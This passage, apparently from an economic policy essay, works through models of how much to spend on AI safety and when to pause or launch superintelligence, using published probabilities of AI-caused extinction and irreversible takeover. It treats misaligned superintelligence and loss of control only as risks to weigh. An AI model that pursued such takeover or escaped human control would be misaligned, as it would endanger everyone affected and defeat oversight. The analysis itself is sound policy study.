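Average risk is five times as high in the second row as in the first, but average spending is only about two and a half times as high. The mean over simulations isn't necessarily what a government should spend when it doesn't know which simulation is right. In the runs with no spending, the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

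### Ten years of spending counted as one

The recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP a year costs more than it is worth by the model's own values. With GDP at $85,000 per person, it comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years. Jones reports that it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. In his introduction, he values avoiding the entire 1% risk at only $100,000 per person and suggests spending 5–10% of income a year to avoid it.

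The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice enter the calculation as if they were one. Charging for all ten years divides the 423 in the condition by ten:

e^(6.93s) = 42.3 × δ0 × (1 − s)²

The risk above which spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to 2.4%, so at Jones's 1% baseline the best choice is to spend nothing. The figures in Jones's slides lead to the same result. Spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which means paying $85,000 per person for a benefit worth $25,000. The first dollars reduce risk more than the average dollar, but on this curve even they return less than half their cost.

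The simulations have the same problem, so correcting them would greatly increase the number of runs with no spending. The abstract of Jones's book-chapter version repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. At a 1% risk, modest concern for the future would be enough to support that conclusion. If the household also values one future generation the size of the present one, as in the last row of the table, the corrected condition gives 4.9% of GDP a year.

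### The disputed probabilities in the model

The next table extends Jones's spending calculations to the probabilities that superforecasters, researchers and safety specialists give. The results come from solving both versions of the condition with every input except the risk at his baseline. The figures for 1% in the middle column are his, and the rest are new calculations. Each row uses the published probability as the risk for the next ten years.

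| Baseline risk | Jones's condition | All ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5.3% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% (AI experts in the 2022 tournament) | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% (median researcher on some questions) | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 25% (median at the 2026 safety summit) | 48.2% | 25.5% |
| 50% (the most pessimistic specialists) | 54.5% | 32.6% |

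In the right-hand column, recommended spending is zero at a 1% risk and about twice the share of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid at a 5% risk, so anyone using it needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. Even going from 3% to 5% triples the budget. The difference between 25% and 50% matters much less, because it raises the budget by only about a quarter and no country is likely to spend a quarter of its GDP on AI safety.

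Recommended spending rises slowly with the probability because each extra year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk. If the baseline risk doubles, one more halving brings the removable part back to where it was. That would cost another 10% of GDP a year over a decade, and people choose to spend slightly less than that because they are already giving up a lot of consumption. So each doubling of the probability, whether from 5% to 10% or from 25% to 50%, adds less than 10 percentage points to annual spending.

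This pattern depends on the shape of the risk function, for which there is hardly any evidence. Jones also gives a rougher calculation, in which spending 1% more always cuts the risk by 0.01%. Multiplying this effect by a 1% risk and by 180, the number of years of average consumption that $10 million would buy, gives spending of 1.8% of GDP. On this assumption there is no threshold, because the first dollars are extremely productive, and spending rises almost in proportion to the probability. Counting all ten years of cost, recommended spending would be 0.07% of GDP at a risk of 0.38%, 0.9% at 5% and 8.3% at 50%. An analyst who believes that a few cheap safety measures would do a lot of good and that further money would do little should prefer these smaller figures, and would then find that the probability matters across the whole range.

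### When safety measures work less well

The threshold is the probability at which the first dollar of safety spending just pays for itself, so it rises if that dollar removes less risk. Jones notes that recommended spending falls to zero at his 1% baseline if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk as he assumed. The next table covers other cases, again with both versions of the condition.

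| Assumption about safety spending | Threshold, Jones's condition | Threshold, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| Half the risk is removable, and a year's GDP removes half of that | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| Both figures are 20% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Both figures are 80% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

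If two governments both accept the researchers' 5% estimate, one that thinks half the risk is removable would spend 8.3% of GDP, while one that thinks only a fifth is removable would spend nothing. Better evidence about what safety research achieves could therefore matter as much as agreement on the probability. Even if both effectiveness figures are 80%, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is below the corrected threshold.

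Smaller programmes can still pass the test. In his slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which comes to $1 trillion over ten years. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, that spending breaks even if it removes 0.03 percentage points of risk. This is 8% of the risk estimated by the superforecasters, 3% of Jones's estimate and 0.6% of the researchers'. On the baseline curve, $1 trillion would remove about 1.2% of the risk, whatever its size, which is enough to break even if the risk is 5% but not if it is 1%. If the first safety projects are unusually good value, as they may be in a field with little funding, the curve underestimates their effect and the spending could break even at 1% too.

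### Objections to the model

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" and agreed that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. But he raised several doubts in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023). (The date must be a mistake, since the paper is from 2025.) He questioned, for example, whether safety spending can be separated from slowing AI down. Most of the safety measures researchers propose would also affect how fast AI develops, so adopting them would mean giving up some of AI's benefits as well as spending money. Lashkari put total investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP. It is hard to see how a country could usefully spend 8% of GDP on making AI safe while spending 1% on building it, unless it paid companies to hold back.

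Readers of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), asked how much risk a dollar removes. One pointed out that people in AI safety often accuse each other of making the danger worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. In the paper's simulations, spending may have no effect on the risk, but it never increases it. If some spending did increase it, a higher probability of catastrophe could be a reason to spend more slowly and check the results, rather than to spend more.

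Lashkari also suggested climate change as a closer parallel than Covid. Its trends are more predictable than AI's and its dangers more concrete. He put US spending on limiting it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP. Like Chevalier's asteroid example, this comparison shows how far the model's recommendations exceed what governments usually spend on distant dangers, but not whether the usual amounts are right.

Jones also had doubts about his model because it counts only death and so omits catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a small group gaining lasting control of the economy and government. Including these outcomes would raise the probability of catastrophe but lower the average loss, since people would still be alive, so recommended spending could rise or fall. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence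 would harm people. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance that it would could halve the part of the baseline risk that comes from misalignment. If all of the baseline risk came from misalignment, recommended spending would fall from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP for someone who started with a 10% risk, and from 8.3% to almost nothing for someone who started with 5%.

Jones's model also treats p as a known number. Lashkari mentioned ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst probability one considers plausible. A government that followed this rule and regarded 50% as plausible would spend as if 50% were correct, however many experts said 0.38%. It would still have to decide which probabilities were plausible, so the rule doesn't avoid the dispute over p. Lashkari's suggestion that governments could learn about the danger while AI develops is more useful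 in practice, because a government that can revise its budget every year doesn't have to commit to ten years of spending on today's estimate.

Some readers of the online post thought $10 million per life was far too much when good charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* replies that the $10 million reflects what Americans would pay to reduce their own risk of death, while the $5,000 is the price of saving a stranger. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should give to whatever does so most cheaply. The same post extends Jones's rough calculation to people who care slightly about strangers, using foreign aid budgets to estimate how much they care. This raises the recommended spending from 1.8% to 4% of GDP, because AI safety protects everyone in the world. The extension doesn't correct for the ten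 years of cost, but it shows that the model leaves out a benefit most people would count.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to bring abundance but people give up a fraction of their consumption every year forever. They find that people would accept giving up a very high fraction, even when γ is 1, and they call current underinvestment in safety "colossal". However, this is the fraction people would give up to remove all the risk, so it is only an upper limit on sensible spending.

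The probability of catastrophe hardly matters for some decisions about safety spending. Gan asks whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from research on more capable AI, if a regulator has already limited how much customers may lose. In the baseline case, customers are the cheaper source if they will receive more than 63.5% of the company's computing power once the most dangerous stage of development is over. Gan gets the same threshold whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. If the limit on customers' losses stays fixed, a lower probability reduces what safety research can achieve but doesn't change which source is cheaper.

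## How the case for slowing or stopping AI changes with the probability

A higher probability of catastrophe nearly always strengthens the case for spending on safety. The case for stopping AI also depends on what people would give up by stopping. Someone might accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for another century of life but not for a higher income. So in some models, raising the probability from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the researchers' 5% reverses the recommendation, while in others even 50% isn't high enough to justify stopping.

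### How many years to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the optimal time to run AI drops abruptly from 40 years at an annual risk (h) of 1% to zero at 2%. This result comes from a simple model in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy their higher consumption for ever.

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by the growth rate, g. It also carries a probability h of ending every life. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. If v stands for this ratio, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

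h × v < g

With v at 6 and g at 10%, using AI for even the first year is a mistake unless the annual risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. Jones's two examples fall on either side of that threshold, and he calls both "completely made up".

The utility curvature, γ, has a large effect on when to stop but none on whether to start. As people get richer they have more to lose, so v rises. In the logarithmic case, where γ is 1, v rises by only 1 each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7. With an annual risk of 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. By then consumption is 55 times its starting level, and people have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, reaching 10 takes 2.4 years and the total risk is 2%.

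In the logarithmic case, oddly, a lower annual risk leads people to accept a higher total risk. The best running time is 1/h − 60 years, where h is the annual risk. At an annual risk of 1.5%, that is under seven years, with a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, it is 140 years, with a total risk of 50%. With γ at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk.

To compare the published probabilities with this switching point, we have to assume a period over which the danger is spread. An annual risk of 1.7% accumulates to about 15% over ten years, 39% over 30 years and 81% over a century. The researchers' 5% is below the switching point even if all the danger falls within a decade. An estimate of 50% is above it if the danger falls within 10 or 30 years, but below it if the danger is spread evenly over a century. But a century is probably too long, because h is the risk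 from running an AI for a year that can make the economy grow by 10%, and no such AI exists yet.

The switching point also differs between people. Jones observes that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be willing to accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept an annual risk of up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

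One weakness of the model is that the economy doesn't grow at all without AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Tom Houlden has explored versions of the model with ordinary growth and with safety improvements during a pause. By a rough calculation, if the economy would have grown by 2% anyway, a year of AI adds only eight percentage points, and the switching point falls from 1.7% to 1.3%. It falls further if one counts the later growth that extinction would prevent.

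### The highest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1% a year. The danger is now a single probability of extinction when society adopts AI, which is closer to the question in most surveys. Jones again finds the risk cutoff (δ*) by comparing the value of the future with and without AI.

When γ is 2, a year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6 units of satisfaction, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. Without AI, all future years together are worth about 325 units, with distant years counting for less. With AI, growth of 10% a year brings people close to the maximum sooner and raises the total to 342 units. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite wealth on the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually have brought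 people close to the maximum anyway.

Better medicine makes a much larger difference, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total is 458 units and the cutoff is 29%. The table compares Jones's cutoffs with four of the published probabilities.

| What AI brings | γ | Cutoff | 0.38% | 3% | 5% | 50% |
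|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | Go ahead | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 10% growth, half the deaths | 1.01 | 57% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 10% growth, half the deaths | 2 | 29% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |
| 10% growth, half the deaths | 3 | 26.5% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |

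At the superforecasters' 0.38%, going ahead is better in every row. At the researchers' 5%, stopping is better in two rows, both of which leave out any improvement in medicine. The 25% median from the 2026 safety summit is just low enough to justify going ahead in all three rows with fewer deaths. At 50%, stopping is better in every row but one.

When γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, the researchers' figure of 5% is a tenth of a percentage point above the cutoff, so small changes to the other inputs can change the recommendation. If a year of life is worth five times annual consumption instead of six, the cutoff rises to 5.7% and 5% becomes acceptable. If AI brings growth of 5% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff falls to 3.2%. If AI also reduces the death rate by just a tenth, the cutoff rises to 9.7%. The recommendation at 5% therefore depends on whether AI brings even modest medical progress.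 Progress this modest would not change the recommendation at 0.38% or 50%.

If AI halved deaths but added no extra growth, the cutoff would be about 26%, only three percentage points lower than if it did both. So for someone who puts the probability of extinction between 5% and 25%, the case for slowing or stopping AI depends almost entirely on its expected effect on health rather than on incomes.

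The results also depend on how much weight people give to the distant future. Jones tries a much lower discount rate in the case where AI brings immediate infinite wealth. With γ at 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. At a 50% probability of catastrophe, the lower discount rate therefore supports stopping if AI does nothing for health, but going ahead if it halves the death rate.

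Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse, and by their standards all of his cutoffs are too high. His model also implies that if γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

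Growiec and Prettner find a similar split in *The Economics of p(doom)*. When γ is above 1, the best policy allows very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, it allows much more, and the amount rises with the growth AI brings. They also consider a danger that builds up as consumption rises, so that each year of faster growth makes the next year riskier. In that version, going ahead is essentially never better when γ is well above 1. Someone who accepts such values doesn't need to settle whether the probability is 5% or 50%, since only a very low probability could justify going ahead. Jones's results on medicine are the main reason to resist this conclusion.

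### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom assumes a far larger medical benefit and considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, gives people more years on average if

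(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. By this calculation, every published probability below near-certainty leads to the same advice.

The 97% cutoff comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%, and a person who believed in a 50% risk should refuse. By the same formula, compensating for a 0.38% risk would take about eight extra weeks of life, a 5% risk just over two years, and a 50% risk 40 years. An AI that cured several common cancers might justify a 5% risk for people now alive, but a 50% risk would require something close to a cure for ageing.

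Some people say that exposing the whole species to a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible, like playing Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with a world in which nobody dies. However, heart patients choose the operation for themselves, while whoever launches a superintelligence also chooses for people who would have refused.

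### How long to wait for a safer AI

Bostrom's second model includes the option of delaying AI until it is safer. It assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people die of other causes annually.

Suppose the risk is now 30% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers it by three percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, and 70% of them would have survived the launch. That is a loss of about 1.75 points, which is less than the three gained, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is only 10%, a year's delay lowers it by one point, but more than 2% of people die who would have survived the launch, so it's better to launch.

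The exact break-even risk is

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

where m0 is the death rate before the launch (0.025), m1 is the death rate afterwards (0.0007), and k is the rate at which the risk falls. For a 10% fall each year, k is 0.105 in continuous time and p* is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. One that starts at 20% takes eight months, and one that starts at 5% is already low enough.

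The delays for 5%, 20% and 50% in the next table are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The formula gives the rest.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once it is below | 0.38% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | 19% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
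| 50% | 3.4% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A risk of 0.38% never justifies waiting, even if safety research could remove 99% of it in a year. At 5%, a short delay is worthwhile if safety research is very productive. At 50%, the best delay depends more on how fast safety research progresses than on small changes in the probability. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is still best even with a 50% chance of extinction, because more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save.

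That last result is hard to accept, and it no longer holds under ordinary discounting. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, most of the 1,400 years count for little. The risk above which never launching is better than launching immediately then falls from 97% to about 44%, so with no safety progress, a person who believes the risk is 50% should never launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that person should wait 11 years instead of nine. A person who believes the risk is 5% should still launch immediately.

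Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, with the same discounting, the best delay at a 50% risk falls from 11 years to less than seven. He then allows for people valuing their 1,000th year less than their 50th, which is why few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. This raises the best delay to a little over eight years. In all three versions, a 5% risk implies no delay and a 50% risk implies a delay of several years, if the risk falls by 10% a year.

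Safety progress may not be steady, however. Bostrom expects it to be fastest in the months after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing at its design. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, usually for a few months or years. Developers could also test the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passed. If he is right about the timing, a high probability of catastrophe may not support slowing AI research today.

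### Objections to Bostrom's numbers

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is lower because many people alive today are young. It will rise as they age, so 2.5% is more reasonable for a delay of several decades. If the risk falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% for the first year reduces the break-even risk from 19% to about 6%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then wait a few years instead of launching immediately. Someone who puts it at 5% should still launch immediately, though 5% is only slightly below the break-even risk.

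Bostrom points out that a single average also hides conflicts between people. Under the original formula, with the risk falling by 10% a year, someone who believes the risk is 50% should want to wait about four months if they have ten years to live, and almost 13 years if they have 60. A government that gave extra weight to the old and the sick would launch sooner.

The most important objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He acknowledges that a full assessment would have to include them, and in earlier work he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also describes a model by Damon Binder that weighs the danger of AI against the danger that another disaster will destroy humanity during the delay. In such a model, ordinary deaths during a delay don't count, because humanity continues.

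Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait until the risk from AI is below 0.94%. That takes 38 years if the risk starts at 50% and 16 years if it starts at 5%. If it starts at 0.38%, there is no reason to wait. The difference between 0.38% and 5% therefore matters to an analyst whose main concern is humanity's survival, though one who counts only existing people can often treat them alike.

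The cure for ageing in Bostrom's analysis is also uncertain, and it might arrive without superintelligence. If less powerful AI or ordinary research sharply reduced death rates, people could wait decades for a safer system and lose little. Bostrom accepts this and finds that delays become longer, though only modestly with a 3% discount rate. His large cutoffs therefore require enormous medical progress that would be hard to achieve without superintelligence.

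### What a one-year pause might achieve

Two recent papers by the economist Li Gan model the AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also uses the group's judgement that regulation could reduce this to 40%. Gan adds the assumption that the regulation is a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to achieve that reduction.

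The companion paper repeats the calculation with lower starting probabilities but the same proportional effect of the pause. The last row below extends this to the superforecasters' estimate.

| Probability at full speed | After a 12-month pause | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 |
| 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.24 |

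These reductions can be compared with the deaths Bostrom attributes to delay. If successful AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's pause would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of people at current death rates, or 2.5% at his constant rate. The pause saves more lives than are lost to the delay if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is above about 1.2% on the first figure, or 4% on the second. The researchers' estimate of 5% is above both thresholds, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below both. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted value, the thresholds rise to about 2% and 6.6%, and the researchers' estimate falls between them.

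The comparison overstates how quickly AI would save lives, since even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone. It also gives the pause the benefit of the doubt, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

Slowing down can even increase the danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a dangerous system in use, which grows with time, from the risk of creating a more powerful one, which arises at each advance. If safety research achieves nothing, slower progress prolongs the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. In that case, extending the period from 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power companies use for research raises the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points from the 75% baseline.

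A 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, because the supply of computing power would keep growing during the pause and companies would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause starting in month 15 would raise the probability by almost eight points, because the systems would already be dangerous and society would have to live with them for another year. Knowing that the probability of catastrophe is high isn't enough to tell which case applies.

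### Why Gan's comparisons don't depend on the probability

Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. No policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below 57% of the fitted value. At 69% or more, one policy that works is to put all computing power into safety research for a year and then resume development on the original schedule, using the spare computing power for more safety research. At 69%, this policy would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Neither threshold changes when Gan replaces 75% with 25%, 10% or 5%.

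They stay the same because Gan tightens the limit in proportion to the danger. The limit for the three leading companies together is about 4.9% a month at an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe, and 0.18% at 5%. If the danger and the limit both become 27 times smaller, companies need the same proportional reduction in risk, and safety research takes just as long to achieve it.

If a government instead wrote a fixed 4.9% limit into law, whether companies had to slow down would depend on the probability of catastrophe. A simple rescaling of Gan's figures suggests that if the true probability at full speed were 5%, the monthly risk would peak at about 4.4%, so the limit would never force anyone to slow down. If the probability were 10%, the risk would peak at 9%, and companies would have to slow down near the end. Gan acknowledges that keeping the old limit would be a much looser promise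 and doesn't study it. The 57% and 69% thresholds therefore don't show that a regulator can ignore the probability when choosing the limit.

The same proportionality explains why the probability doesn't affect which source of computing power for safety research is cheaper. Gan extends this result to starting probabilities from 5% to 90%. But the choice reduces risk by less when the probability is low. One case assumes that customers can't use the computing power that becomes available once development is finished. In that case, slowing capability research in addition to taking computing power from customers removes a further 0.91 percentage points of risk if the probability at full speed is 75%, but only 0.07 points if it is 5%.

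If two policies require the same sacrifice and each removes a fixed share of the risk, the one that removes the larger share is better at any probability. But when one policy requires a greater sacrifice, a government has to decide whether the extra safety justifies it, and the sacrifice doesn't shrink as the probability of catastrophe falls. The first of the two papers reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss of services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. It can therefore show a government how to slow AI down with little loss of services, but not whether doing so is worthwhile.

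### Growing quickly through a dangerous period

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that a higher probability of catastrophe could be a reason for speed as well as caution. He suggested that humanity may be at a stage where it is rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As incomes rise, people value additional consumption less and survival more, so societies put more of their resources into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth raises the danger in each year of this stage but may lower the total danger by shortening the stage.

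Suppose the dangerous stage would last 50 years with an annual risk of 0.5%, which gives a total risk of 22%. If faster growth shortens the stage to 25 years but raises the annual risk to 0.8%, the total falls to 18%. If the annual risk more than doubles, the total rises instead. The starting probability doesn't determine whether faster growth lowers the total risk, which depends on how much the annual risk rises and how much time the growth saves.

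The argument is weaker for AI than for growth in general because it relies on societies becoming rich, deciding to spend more on safety and having time for the spending to take effect. If AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months, most of the danger could come before any of that happens. Slower AI progress combined with faster safety research would be better, if governments could arrange it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that even a few years of this could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

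According to Gan, Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have since shown that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. Jones's cutoffs leave this out because his model assumes no extinction risk without AI. If other threats carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a successful AI removed it, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%, with γ at 2 and no other medical benefit. The model would then favor developing AI at a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of advising against it. The cutoff would fall if AI created new dangers, such as cheap biological weapons.

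Trammell and Aschenbrenner also separate the risk that accumulates with time from the risk that comes with each advance, as does Gan. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% because dangerous systems may be in use for decades, they have a reason to shorten that period. If their 5% instead reflects the chance that creating the first superintelligence might go wrong, they have a reason to delay that step until it is safer. Surveys that ask only for the total probability would record the same answer in both cases.

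## Whether the published figures measure what the models need

Superforecasters' 0.38% and AI researchers' 5% are estimates of different things, and neither is the input that Jones's spending model needs. That input, the baseline risk δ0, is the probability that AI causes extinction within about ten years if companies develop it and nobody spends anything to make it safer. The table compares δ0 with what the main published figures cover.

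| Who gave the figure | Event | Figure | Period | Assumes advanced AI? | Expected safety efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | By 2100 | No | Some forecasters counted them |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% | By 2100 | No | Some forecasters counted them |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% | No limit | Yes | Not specified |
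| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 100 years | No | Not specified |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% | No limit | No | Not specified |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5% | By 2070 | No | Counted |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | A century | No | Counted |
| Safety summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% | Before 2100 | No | Not specified |
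| AI Futures Project's example, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | 75% | 18 months | Yes | New regulation left out |
| Baseline in Jones's model | Extinction | 1% | About 10 years | Yes | Left out |

Jones's model counts only deaths, whereas the researchers' answers to the direct questions also cover outcomes other than extinction, as Portfolio warns. Some of their 5% may therefore not belong in the model, but the survey didn't ask respondents to divide their answers. If half of the 5% referred to outcomes that people survive, the remaining 2.5% would still be more than six times the superforecasters' figure.

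### From a century to a decade

Suppose a survey gives a probability p over T years, and the danger is the same every year. The risk in one decade is then

1 − (1 − p)^(10/T)

For small risks, this is close to dividing p by the number of decades. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% in 2022, 78 years before 2100, so it comes to about 0.05% a decade. The next table converts other figures the same way. The spending shares are new calculations, first with Jones's condition and then with all ten years of spending counted as a cost.

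| Published figure | Risk per decade | Jones's condition | All ten years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 5.6% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 5% over a century | 0.51% | 8.5% | 0 |
| 10% over a century | 1.05% | 16.3% | 0 |
| 25% before 2100 | 3.8% | 29.9% | 5.3% |

Under Jones's condition, converting the researchers' 5% figure lowers recommended spending from 32.6% of GDP a year to 8.5%. When all ten years are counted, the conversion lowers it from 8.3% to zero. In that case, a danger that stays constant for a century justifies spending only if its total probability over the century exceeds about 21%.

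But hardly anyone thinks the risk will stay constant. The AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament imply almost no risk before 2030, roughly 0.5% per decade between 2030 and 2050, and 0.4% per decade after that. In 2022, an analyst who accepted this timing and Jones's condition would have recommended spending nothing until 2030 and about 9% of GDP a year in the 2030s.

Those forecasters expected much slower AI progress than has occurred. The researchers' surveys suggest an earlier danger. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2042, and in 2023 they gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if such machines arrived. If the danger comes as soon as the machines do, the risk over the 18 years to 2042 is about 2.5%, or 1.4% a decade, which is nearly three times the figure for a constant danger. Under Jones's condition, this higher risk justifies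 spending about 19% of GDP a year, though it still justifies no spending when all ten years are counted.

Some specialists think most of the danger is even closer. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Without any conversion, that figure implies spending at least 39.5% of GDP a year under Jones's condition, or 15.8% with all ten years counted. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Someone who agrees with them should use the unconverted figures.

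It is also unclear how much survey respondents consider the time period they are asked about. In 2023, adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made little difference to the answers. This is reasonable if nearly all the danger falls within a century, and one reader of the online post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought it far-fetched that much of it would come later. But the answers would also have changed little if respondents hardly noticed the time limit. Such respondents might still say 5% if asked about the next ten years, in which case it would be a mistake to divide their 100-year answer by ten to estimate the risk per decade. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about the next ten years.

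Converting a century's risk to a decade's also assumes that safety work protects people only while they are paying for it. If this decade's research made AI safer for the next 30 years, the relevant part of a 5% risk spread evenly over the century would be about 1.5%, not 0.5%. If the benefits lasted the whole century, it would be the full 5%, though people now alive would lose fewer years of life to deaths far in the future. The length of the dangerous period matters less in Jones's model if the total risk stays the same. At a 1% risk, recommended spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the catastrophe would come after five years and 10.2% if it would come after 20, because a longer period gives people more years to spend.

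### If advanced AI never arrives

Jones's risk cutoff, from *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies to a society that could adopt a powerful AI and has to decide whether to do so. The relevant probability is the risk if it goes ahead. Most published figures also average in futures where nobody builds such an AI. If a catastrophe can happen only when someone does, then

risk if built = overall risk ÷ chance that someone builds it

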